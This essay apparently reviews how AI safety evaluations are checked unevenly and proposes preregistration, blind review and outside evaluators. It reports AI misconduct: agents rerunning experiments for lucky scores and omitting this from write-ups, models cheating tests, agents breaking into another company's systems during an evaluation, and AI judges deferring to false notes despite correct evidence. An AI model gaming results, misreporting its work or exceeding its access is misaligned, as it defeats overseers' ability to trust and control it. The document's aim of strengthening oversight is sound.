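Gringras found two bugs in related tests by comparing the raw answers with their scores. One created a false 48-point gap between scores for factual recall, and the other made it look as if models never admitted uncertainty. Researchers tend to investigate results this extreme, but they could easily miss a bug that turned a mediocre safety score into a good one.

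A more basic mistake could have produced false reassurance. The questions that Gringras first registered as a test of sycophancy tested what models knew about AI. No scaffold significantly reduced any model's score on these questions. If nobody had noticed, the study would probably have reported that scaffolds don't make models more sycophantic. On the correct questions, one scaffold reduced Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to sycophancy by 16.8 points.

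Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also built most of the software that ran the tests, so the study is itself partly AI-generated. Gringras took precautions, including hiding the models' identities from the AI judge, and calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model. The benchmarks covered fairly mild problems such as bias and sycophancy, so these effects may differ in size in tests for dangerous abilities.

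### Write-ups that leave out the failures

AI agents can rerun experiments that gave disappointing results before any human reviewer sees them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training models. When the agents struggled, both reran almost identical training until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them.

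Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that other people had invented them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reviewer could therefore check every statement and still get the wrong impression, because the important facts were in the transcripts.

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs in which agents repaired models, and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected cheating. In some of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not edit the description afterwards. This prevents an agent from inventing a justification later, but not from trying the same method again.

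These were attempts to improve models, not to evaluate their safety. But an agent asked to show that a model is safe could also rerun tests that gave alarming results and report only the reassuring ones. Its reviewers could then scrutinize every result they received equally and still end up with a biased view of the model's safety.

These two studies and the one by Gringras show that AI-generated work contains faults that uneven checking could miss, but none of them measured whether a laboratory's own staff check alarming evaluations more closely than reassuring ones.

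### Why reviewers may miss the faults that matter

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that mistakes in AI-generated safety research will be harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice but not those they overlook. An agent may therefore make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them get past reviewers.

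Uneven scrutiny could make this worse. If the people who judge an agent's work during training look less closely at reassuring results, the agent will learn to avoid faults that cause false alarms more than faults that cause false reassurances. Suppose 15 of the 20 faults in the 100 evaluations now produce reassuring results and 5 produce alarming ones. Reviewers who catch 30% of the faults behind reassuring results and 80% of those behind alarming ones will leave an average of 10.5 false reassurances and one false alarm. That is 11.5 errors, compared with 9 if they had caught 55% of both, and more of them are false reassurances, the more dangerous kind.

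This is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current mistakes are fairly easy to catch. They also cite evidence that AI systems behave worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

Chen and colleagues respond to the concern by choosing problems where they can use existing benchmarks, rather than a reviewer's opinion, to test whether a repair has worked. This leaves less room for a reviewer's preferences, but somebody still has to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. The mistaken sycophancy questions show that a precise score doesn't guarantee that it does.

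Other sciences can often correct such errors later, when a new experiment fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because a laboratory may discover that its assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a dangerous model.

The risk is greatest when managers combine many evaluations into one decision. Suppose ten evaluations all suggest a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. AI-generated evaluations are especially likely to share assumptions when copies of the same model produce them.

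Reviewers may check each evaluation carefully and still miss an assumption that all the evaluations share. Ten alarming results would probably prompt someone to look for a common fault, but ten reassuring results can look like ten separate reasons to release the model.

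## How could an AI laboratory build these measures into its review?

Results-blind review would change a laboratory's routine more than accountability or considering the opposite, but researchers have already written rules for much of it. Reviewers can approve an evaluation in advance only if it has a fixed plan, so a laboratory would start with preregistration. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", although several proposals for it now exist.

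### Preregistration and reporting standards for AI evaluations

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a preregistration template for studies of how AI agents behave, where trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies. As a demonstration, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring in language models, varying details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher who ran them all could have supported any of these conclusions by reporting only one version.

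In the template, researchers record the exact model version and prompts, the settings, and the limit on retries. They also commit to a main measure, a rule for interpreting it, the instructions for any AI judge, and a way of handling refusals and garbled answers. They then confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for whole evaluation projects. A team settles its goals, design and plan, then registers them. It may change an earlier choice, but must document and justify the change. Carro and colleagues point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems favourably. They write that recent reports on new models from some of the largest developers explain very little about why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they ran others.

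*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It should also give the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong and state whether the company registered them in advance. Two other items relevant to uneven scrutiny are how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. But STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation, so a company can satisfy the preregistration item by stating that it didn't preregister anything.

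Current reporting falls well short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from AI benchmarks of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result.

### A procedure for one evaluation

A registered plan protects against asymmetric scrutiny only if reviewers judge it before they know the result. A laboratory could therefore combine these templates with the steps of a registered report. For the evaluation of whether a new model will switch off monitoring software, the procedure might go like this:

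1. The team registers the question, the model version, the scenarios, the code and the scoring instructions. It also registers a threshold for calling the model safe and the circumstances in which it will rerun the test.
2. Reviewers judge the plan without seeing any results and ask for changes. They approve it only if they would accept either answer from it.
3. The AI agent runs the approved code. A system that the agent can't edit logs every run, including those that crash.
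4. Reviewers look for faults before they learn the result.
5. The laboratory releases the result to reviewers and managers at the same time.
6. Reviewers check the work against the plan and report any departures. They don't reopen the scenarios or the threshold.

The existing proposals for AI include registering a plan and reporting departures from it. The idea of advance approval comes from journals, and the claim that it would make a laboratory's review of safety evaluations fairer is an inference, though a strong one.

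The threshold shows why advance approval is useful. Suppose the team will call the model safe if it never switches off the monitor in 100 runs. A model that switches it off 1% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of passing. With 300 runs, the chance falls to 5%. Reviewers who see only the plan have to decide how many runs would be convincing, but they may not think to ask for more if they have already seen 100 clean runs.

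The rules for reruns need the same care. For example, *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of an AI system that writes personalised content, fixed its scoring and stopping rules before the formal test, capped the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. It also barred the researchers, once they had seen the results on the formal dataset, from using that dataset to tune the system and then presenting it again as independent evidence.

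If a laboratory responds to an alarming result by retraining the model until it passes the same scenarios, the model may have learned to handle those scenarios and little else. The plan should therefore set aside other scenarios that nobody uses until the retrained model is ready.

Reviewers will sometimes notice a serious flaw only after they see the result. A journal can publish the paper with a discussion of the flaw, but a laboratory that relies on a flawed result might release a dangerous model. The laboratory could record the objection beside the registered result and run a new registered evaluation to settle it. If the flaw is in shared code, the team should fix it in every evaluation that uses that code, including those with results nobody wanted to question. Any restriction on the model would stay in place until the new evaluation is complete. This rule is also an inference, and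 it deliberately favours caution.

Some plans are too sensitive to publish because they describe how to test for weapons knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing a report's sensitive details with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. A laboratory could deposit these plans the same way, so that an outsider holds a dated copy the laboratory can't alter.

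### Looking for faults before the result is known

Approving a plan doesn't catch every fault, because many appear only when the code runs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites research that found significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code. Reviewers should look for such errors before they know the result.

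The laboratory could borrow from blind analysis by mixing the new model's transcripts with transcripts from several older models and removing the names. A reviewer who found that the AI judge was marking evasive answers as safe would then correct it without knowing which model's score the correction would lower. Staff who use the models every day may still recognise their style.

The team can also test the evaluation on models whose behaviour it already knows. It could train one model to switch off monitors and check that the evaluation detects this, then test a model that cannot switch them off and check that this model passes. If either check fails, the evaluation is faulty, whatever the new model's score. Registered reports use similar quality checks.

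When there is no time to hide results, reviewers can check a random sample of all finished evaluations for faults. If one evaluation in ten is still faulty after normal review, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty evaluation. A computer should draw the sample, because a person would be tempted to choose results that look odd.

Such a sample would also measure uneven scrutiny. If the second check finds more leftover faults in reassuring evaluations than in alarming ones, that suggests the first check was uneven. To confirm this, the laboratory would also have to count the faults that the first reviewers caught, because reassuring evaluations may have had more faults to begin with.

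### When an agent rehearses before registering

Preregistration works in clinical trials partly because a trial is too expensive to run repeatedly. An AI agent, however, can run an evaluation hundreds of times in an afternoon and then register the version that gave the best answer. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer stops anyone from repeating them until they get the result they want.

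Suppose an agent drafts 15 versions of the monitoring scenarios. With the bluntest wording, the model switches off the monitor in 6% of runs, and with the gentlest, in 0.1%. If the agent registers the gentlest version, the model has a 74% chance of completing 300 new runs without switching off the monitor, and reviewers would see a careful plan followed exactly. The new runs protect against luck, but not against choosing a wording that rarely provokes the behaviour.

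Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts isn't misconduct, but readers need to know that it happened. But honest disclosure is hard to guarantee when the researcher is an AI agent. In Epoch AI's test, one agent barely mentioned its repeated runs and the other left them out.

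A laboratory has an advantage over a journal here because it owns the computers. It can log every run automatically and attach the complete history to the plan, so reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's account. They can then ask why the agent dropped the other 14 versions, or require the team to register all 15 with a rule for combining them. Vaccaro suggests one such rule, reporting the worst case, and the model in the example would fail under it.

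A laboratory could also register its evaluations before it finishes training a model, which would stop an agent from fitting the test to that model's quirks. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) took a similar approach. It first tested 14 existing models, then registered its datasets, 11 configurations and rules for analysis. It applied these to six models that companies released later, so nobody could have run the final test in advance. Registration wouldn't fully solve the problem of gentle wording, because scenarios that rarely provoke the current model may not provoke the next one either.

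### Exploratory work and urgent results

Much safety research is exploratory. Researchers talk to a model for days, notice something strange and follow it up. Vaccaro's template allows this as long as researchers label the work as exploratory, and recommends a separate registered study to confirm what they find.

It also allows a plan with stages, as long as the researchers fix the rules for moving between them in advance. In Vaccaro's example, researchers switch to a harder set of questions, prepared earlier, if the model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. A safety team could write a similar rule for a model that recognises it is being tested. The team would prepare a more realistic set of scenarios and state how often the model must mention the test before they switch.

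Whether a laboratory needs registration depends on what it wants to claim. A single transcript of a model switching off its monitor shows that the model can do so, however the researchers came across it. They still have to rule out a bug, but they don't need a registered threshold. A claim that the model rarely or never does this needs registration more, because researchers who find nothing in a week of exploration may have looked in the wrong places. It makes sense to reserve the full procedure for evaluations the laboratory will cite as evidence of safety and for claims about how often something happens.

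Alarming results can also be too urgent for a second review. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A laboratory should stop a run like that without waiting for reviewers to check the plan.

The laboratory can decide on precautions separately from judging whether a result is sound. A small team that doesn't review the evaluation would watch the runs as they happen, with the power to stop them or restrict access to the model. The plan could also state which results trigger a restriction automatically. Reviewers would then finish their work in the normal way while the model stayed restricted. The laboratory's first response would differ for alarming and reassuring results, but reviewers would check both equally closely.

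### Outside evaluators as an audience

Some AI laboratories have recently brought outside evaluators into their offices, which also gives staff an audience they may have to answer to. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

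OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, describes its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

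The table compares two of these pilots with an assessment that METR completed at Anthropic in October. METR's staffing details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and some of Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Staff and time | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
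| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's research | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it did so and whether the findings depend on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
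| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

These evaluators meet several of the conditions under which accountability tends to help. They are well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and examine how a company reached its conclusions. Transluce's pilot is the most relevant to asymmetric scrutiny because its subject is the evaluations themselves. OpenAI will let Transluce's staff read many transcripts from earlier evaluation runs. If these include repeated runs, Transluce could count how often OpenAI reran evaluations after alarming and after reassuring results. Transluce has not announced a plan to do this, and OpenAI decides which evaluations it sees.

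### Do staff know what the evaluators think?

The evaluators' views are harder to keep unknown. METR and Apollo Research publish a lot about the dangers that worry them, so laboratory staff can guess what kind of argument will impress them. Personal contact makes guessing easier. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges concludes that METR isn't independent enough to be a real check, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

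However, knowing an evaluator's general outlook doesn't tell staff what the evaluator will think of a particular test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who expected METR simply to side with Anthropic or to oppose it would have been wrong.

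Staff who know what their audience wants may drift towards its views. If a laboratory is eager to release a model, some drift towards worried evaluators might be useful, but staff would be conforming rather than scrutinising the evidence better. To make the evaluators' views harder to guess, evaluators could withhold their opinion of an evaluation until staff have recorded their own. The laboratory could also choose at random which evaluator will question each review. Both ideas are inferences from the accountability experiments.

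### Do staff answer before they take a position?

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research explains that until recently outside evaluators often tested the finished model shortly before its public release. This is too late, because by then a laboratory's staff have usually reached their own conclusions and have a launch date to meet.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic had a similar problem. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR asked more than two dozen searching questions about specific parts of a February 2026 report, but Anthropic had already written the text it was defending. In Tetlock's experiments, the effect of accountability depends on when people learn that they will have to justify themselves, not on when they do so. The arrangement may therefore still have helped with later reports, since staff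 who know that METR usually reviews them can expect questions while they write.

The August report shows that such an audience can catch a problem in a report's wording, but may do so late. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR had read both versions and, in a review that appeared in November, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

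A laboratory could improve the timing of accountability by telling staff, when it assigns them an evaluation to review, that an outside evaluator will question reviewers about a random fifth of all reviews. Someone who reviews ten evaluations would have an 89% chance of being asked to explain at least one. The evaluator should ask about a reassuring and an alarming result together, to see whether the reviewer treated similar weaknesses alike. The evaluator should also ask what would change the reviewer's mind.

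### What redactions change

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

Redactions of this kind needn't weaken the pressure on staff, because METR saw the evidence and could question them about it. But the redactions make it harder for the public to judge whether METR's own scrutiny was even. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on reassuring results, and readers who can't see the evidence may never notice. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's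 management.

Apollo Research also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Because employees' words are less likely to be published under this rule, they could be less careful, but they could also be more willing to admit doubts about an evaluation, which an audience needs to hear. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger.

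*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger protection for evaluators' independence. Companies would have to disclose financial relationships and couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a laboratory and its auditor. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

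Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. This is fair, but a company will look for mistakes mainly in the passages it dislikes, so the errors that remain will tend to be in its favour. Auditors could compensate by rechecking a random sample of their favourable statements before they publish.

### A question for the review form

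A laboratory could introduce the consider-the-opposite instruction tomorrow by adding a question to its review form:

*Suppose this evaluation had given the opposite result. Which two checks would you have wanted before accepting it? Carry out the equivalent checks now and record what you found.*

The wording is an inference from the experiments. It is limited to two checks because people who struggle to complete a long list may decide that nothing is wrong. Like the successful instruction in 1984, it concerns a specific evaluation rather than the reviewer's fairness. Unlike that instruction, it also requires the reviewer to produce a result that a colleague can inspect.

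Suppose the new model switched off its monitor in none of 300 runs. Had it done so in 90, the team would have reread the transcripts marked unsafe and asked whether the scenarios were too artificial. With no transcripts marked unsafe, the equivalent check is to reread a sample of those marked safe. The question about artificial scenarios still applies, because a model that recognizes an unrealistic scenario as a test may behave well for that reason. The form requires "equivalent" checks because a reviewer who copied the list word for word would look for causes of a false alarm, when an error in this result could only make the model look safer than it is.

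A reviewer of an alarming result may honestly answer that they would have accepted the opposite result without any checks. The alarming result should still get its normal checks, so the form should only add checks.

Reviewers may misjudge how they would have reacted to the opposite result, but a laboratory can look up how it handled past results. If its logs show that the last three alarming evaluations each led to a rerun and a search for bugs, a reviewer of a reassuring evaluation can't credibly claim that an alarming result would have prompted no extra checks. The review form could display this history beside the question.

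The best time to decide which checks to require is before anyone knows the result. Reviewers could list the checks they would want after an alarming result and those they would want after a reassuring one, then explain any difference. This would be part of a results-blind review.

### Cost, goodwill and deadlines

The table compares the three measures as a laboratory might use them. No laboratory appears to have tested them against one another, so the entries are judgments based on the experiments and the arrangements described above.

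| Measure | Cost | Dependence on the reviewer's goodwill | Under a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results-blind review | High for the first plan, lower when the team reuses it | Low at the first review, moderate once reviewers see the result | Strong if reviewers approve the plan early, but managers may grant exceptions |
| Outside evaluators | High | Moderate, because reviewers can prepare a defence | Weak if questions come after the decision |
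| Consider-the-opposite question | A few minutes, plus the checks | High | Weak, because a hurried reviewer can name two trivial checks |

Outside evaluation takes the most skilled labour. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo's pilot will take two person-years if all six members work on it full-time. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. This protects their independence, but somebody else has to fund the work. These teams are also too small to question staff about every evaluation, so it matters that the evaluations they ask about are selected at random.

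Results-blind review takes a lot of work at first because reviewers have to think through scenarios, thresholds and reruns before they see any results. A laboratory can reuse much of the plan for its next model, after replacing scenarios that have leaked into the training data. Journals can't reuse plans this way because each registered report addresses a new question.

McCaslin and colleagues describe teams testing models under intense time pressure because companies release them on aggressive commercial schedules. The first thing such teams drop is likely to be an instruction to think harder. Results-blind review withstands deadlines better because its main stage can take place while the model is still in training, when a delay does little harm. Its main weakness is that a manager can grant an exception in the last week before release. If the laboratory has to record each exception and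 show the record to an outside evaluator, staff will at least know that someone may ask why they needed it.

Reviewers need protected time to ask the consider-the-opposite question when a deadline is near. Before each major evaluation runs, a laboratory could reserve a standard number of hours for checking the result, and have reviewers use all of them even if the result is reassuring. If the score looks good ten minutes into a three-hour check, the reviewer would spend the remaining time looking for reasons it might be wrong.

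## Do these measures work when the reviewer is an AI model?

AI models already write many reviews of research, sometimes where the rules forbid it. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites an analysis by the detection company Pangram, which flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Another conference, ICML 2026, randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on AI use. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Pangram's software classed a larger share of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy, but found signs that many reviewers had ignored it. The policy had almost no effect on papers' scores, but that doesn't show that AI reviewers are even-handed, because many people used AI under both policies and the experiment did not vary the papers'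 results.

### Do AI reviewers judge methods by their results?

The obvious experiment is to give a model two versions of the same paper, one with a positive result and one with a null result, and compare its ratings of the methods. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though some studies come close.

In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), an AI reviewer gave higher scores after researchers inserted unsupported praise into key sections of a paper. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), AI reviewers failed to detect edits that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its claims. One edit changed a claim that a system beat certain rivals into a claim that it beat all existing models. A reviewer that misses such faults could have an asymmetry score of zero simply because it doesn't register what a study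 found.

Lee argues that AI reviewers may miss flawed methods because few published studies report failure, and a model trained on them may not learn to recognize it. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

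Lee proposes experiments to test this but reports none. In one, models would see the designs of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed. Another would compare AI reviews written with and without access to records of failed research.

Even if models do expect success, it isn't clear which results they would favour. A model might treat a null result as a sign that something went wrong. But reviewers are often harsher on null results, so the ones that get published may have better methods than average, and a model could learn to associate null results with rigour.

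### Do models favour their own work?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that AI judges tend to prefer text they wrote. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated peer review, where AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores. When people checked 15 pairs of papers on matching topics, they more often preferred the human-written one. These pairs had the largest score gaps, so they don't show how often the AI reviewers were wrong overall.

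This bias depends on who wrote the work, not on what it found, but it matters if a laboratory's model reviews evaluations that the same model wrote. One precaution is to use a reviewer from another company. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tests a system built on that rule. When checking individual steps of scientific programs, another company's model flagged 72.8% of the faulty steps and 36.0% of the correct ones over eight readings. The model that had written the programs flagged about 26% and 18%. The two models may also differ in ability, so this doesn't prove that the model was lenient because it was reviewing its own work.

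### Measuring a model's asymmetry score

A person who has seen a study's result can't forget it, so experiments usually need separate groups of people. A model can start each session with no memory of the last one, so the same model can rate the same methods without results, with a welcome result and with an unwelcome one.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer for bias towards prestigious universities. They repeatedly sent ten papers to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, changing only the author's name and university. Across 402,500 responses, the model gave lower quality scores in every field to papers attributed to less prestigious universities. Changing the results instead of the author would directly test for asymmetric scrutiny.

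Researchers could test an AI reviewer for uneven scrutiny using a report on whether a new model will switch off monitoring software. They would write three versions: one that omits the result, one in which the new model switched off the monitor in none of 300 runs, and one in which it did so in 90. The reviewer would rate the methods of each version in a new session. The difference between its ratings of the two versions with results would measure the asymmetry, and its rating of the version without a result would be the blind benchmark.

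Researchers can easily repeat the test with an AI model. Suppose they had the model review each version of 50 evaluations ten times, and its scores for the same text had a standard deviation of one point. That random variation would add a margin of error of only about ±0.12 points to the average asymmetry score, so a gap like the 0.71 points among Emerson's human reviewers would be easy to see. But repeated reviews of the same evaluations can't show whether the bias extends to other kinds of evaluation. Researchers would need to test more evaluations to find that out.

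The test should use scores, because accept-or-reject decisions can hide a bias when a model accepts nearly everything. In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) found that four of six models approved more than 98% of 137 manuscripts. Some versions should also contain planted faults. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

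Hiding a paper's results from a model can be difficult, because the model may have learned them in training. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell's study, because its training data included earlier drafts or press coverage. The researchers had to change titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers.

Each version also needs its own session. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI model assessed several comments on the same paper in one conversation, and its early judgments influenced the later ones.

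It is less obvious which results a model would review leniently than which results a person would. Researchers could compare the model's reviews of positive and null results, reassuring and alarming results, or results that do and don't favour its developer. They could also tell the model which result the laboratory hopes for and see whether its scrutiny becomes more uneven.

### When the instructions contain a verdict

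A review request often contains hints about the expected answer, such as an earlier reviewer's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how such a hint affects AI judges that can run code and inspect files to check whether an agent completed a task. They added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it.

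In 67% to 75% of these reversals by two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work. This is an indirect test, since the note concerned a verdict and not a study's result, but it shows that a model with access to evidence may not judge by it.

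A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts helped one of the Claude judges keep its correct verdicts. The note overturned 18% of them without the warning and 5% with it. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. If every note contradicts the judge, as in this experiment, the warning improves overall accuracy only when the judge would have been right more than about 58% of the time without a note.

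Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may be less effective against other kinds of hints. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), earlier scores influenced AI judges, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case tested. A laboratory could instead record a model's verdict before showing the model anyone else's, then ask it to explain any change.

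### Consider-the-opposite prompts for models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a consider-the-opposite prompt reduces a model's asymmetry score. The best evidence comes from a guessing game in which Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (*Failing to Falsify*, 2026) gave models three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. The models proposed more sets of three, learned whether each fitted, and tried to work out the rule. Like people, they often proposed numbers that fitted their current guess, even though they would have learned more from numbers that broke it.

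In one remedy, models were told to make each new set the opposite of the last in some respect, and in another, to work out two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The table shows how often models found the rule, averaged over the published results for six models that reasoned before answering and five that did not. Three models appear in both groups.

| Prompt | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
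|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Find two rules | 57% | 13% |

The average improvement that Jhaveri and colleagues report, from 42% to 56%, holds only for the models that reasoned before answering. Among the others, looking for two rules lowered the success rate. Today's leading models reason before answering, which is encouraging, but the game tests how a model looks for evidence, not how it rates a finished study.

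Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried a simpler prompt, asking ChatGPT "could you be wrong?" after it had answered a question. In one example, ChatGPT's first answer on whether too much choice puts people off choosing omitted the evidence against the idea, and its second answer included it. These demonstrations had no control group. A proper test would also ask "could you be wrong?" after correct answers, because a model that always says yes hasn't become better at spotting its mistakes.

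*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a prompt that asks an AI judge to reconsider its verdict after reading an analysis of its possible biases. The prompt also tells the judge to be as objective as possible, which resembles the appeal to fairness that had little effect on students in 1984. If such a prompt helped, it would be hard to tell which part was responsible.

Having a model compare several cases at once may partly reduce its bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two older models, how people in an invented experiment had responded to a series of bets. The models tended to copy those people's attitudes to losses, and did so just as much whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. When ChatGPT-4o judged all the bets together instead of one at a time, the copied bias disappeared from bets where it would have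 lost money on average. It remained where the possible gain and loss were equal, so neither choice was better on average. A reviewer model that compares studies side by side might likewise become more consistent about clear faults but stay biased in borderline cases.

Researchers can also use models to test how well the original 1984 instruction works. They could ask a model how much its rating would have changed had the result been the opposite, then compare its answer with the actual difference between its ratings in separate sessions, one for each result. A laboratory that only wants a fair rating can skip this question and use the rating the model gave without seeing the result.

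### Does accountability mean anything to a model?

A model has no career or reputation to protect, so it lacks the usual human reasons to prepare for criticism. Telling it that it has an audience could still change its answers, because models respond to the wording of a prompt and their training rewards answers that people approve of. It might then scrutinise the evidence better or just conform to the audience's views.

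There is already evidence that AI reviewers conform to others' views. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), AI referees raised their ratings by an average of 0.53 points after reading confident replies to their criticisms, even though the replies contained no new evidence. Brown and colleagues found that a false claim had the most influence when it came from a "domain expert" and the least when it came from another AI judge. So naming an audience with known views may well shift a model towards those views, as it did with Tetlock's participants.

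Accountability to an audience with unknown views might have very little effect on an AI model. In Brown's experiment, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. But that source had supposedly reviewed the work already and was not going to question the model later.

A direct test would give the model versions of a study with opposite results and vary the audience for its review. Some sessions would mention no audience, some would mention an expert with unknown views who will question the review, and some would mention a manager who hopes to release the model. Others would include an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the audience description. If expecting the expert helps, the asymmetry score should fall and the model should find more planted faults in studies with welcome results. Longer or more balanced explanations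 wouldn't be enough to show improvement, because a model can easily produce those without changing its judgment. To test whether early notice matters as it does for people, some sessions would announce the audience before the model reads the study and others after it has given a rating.

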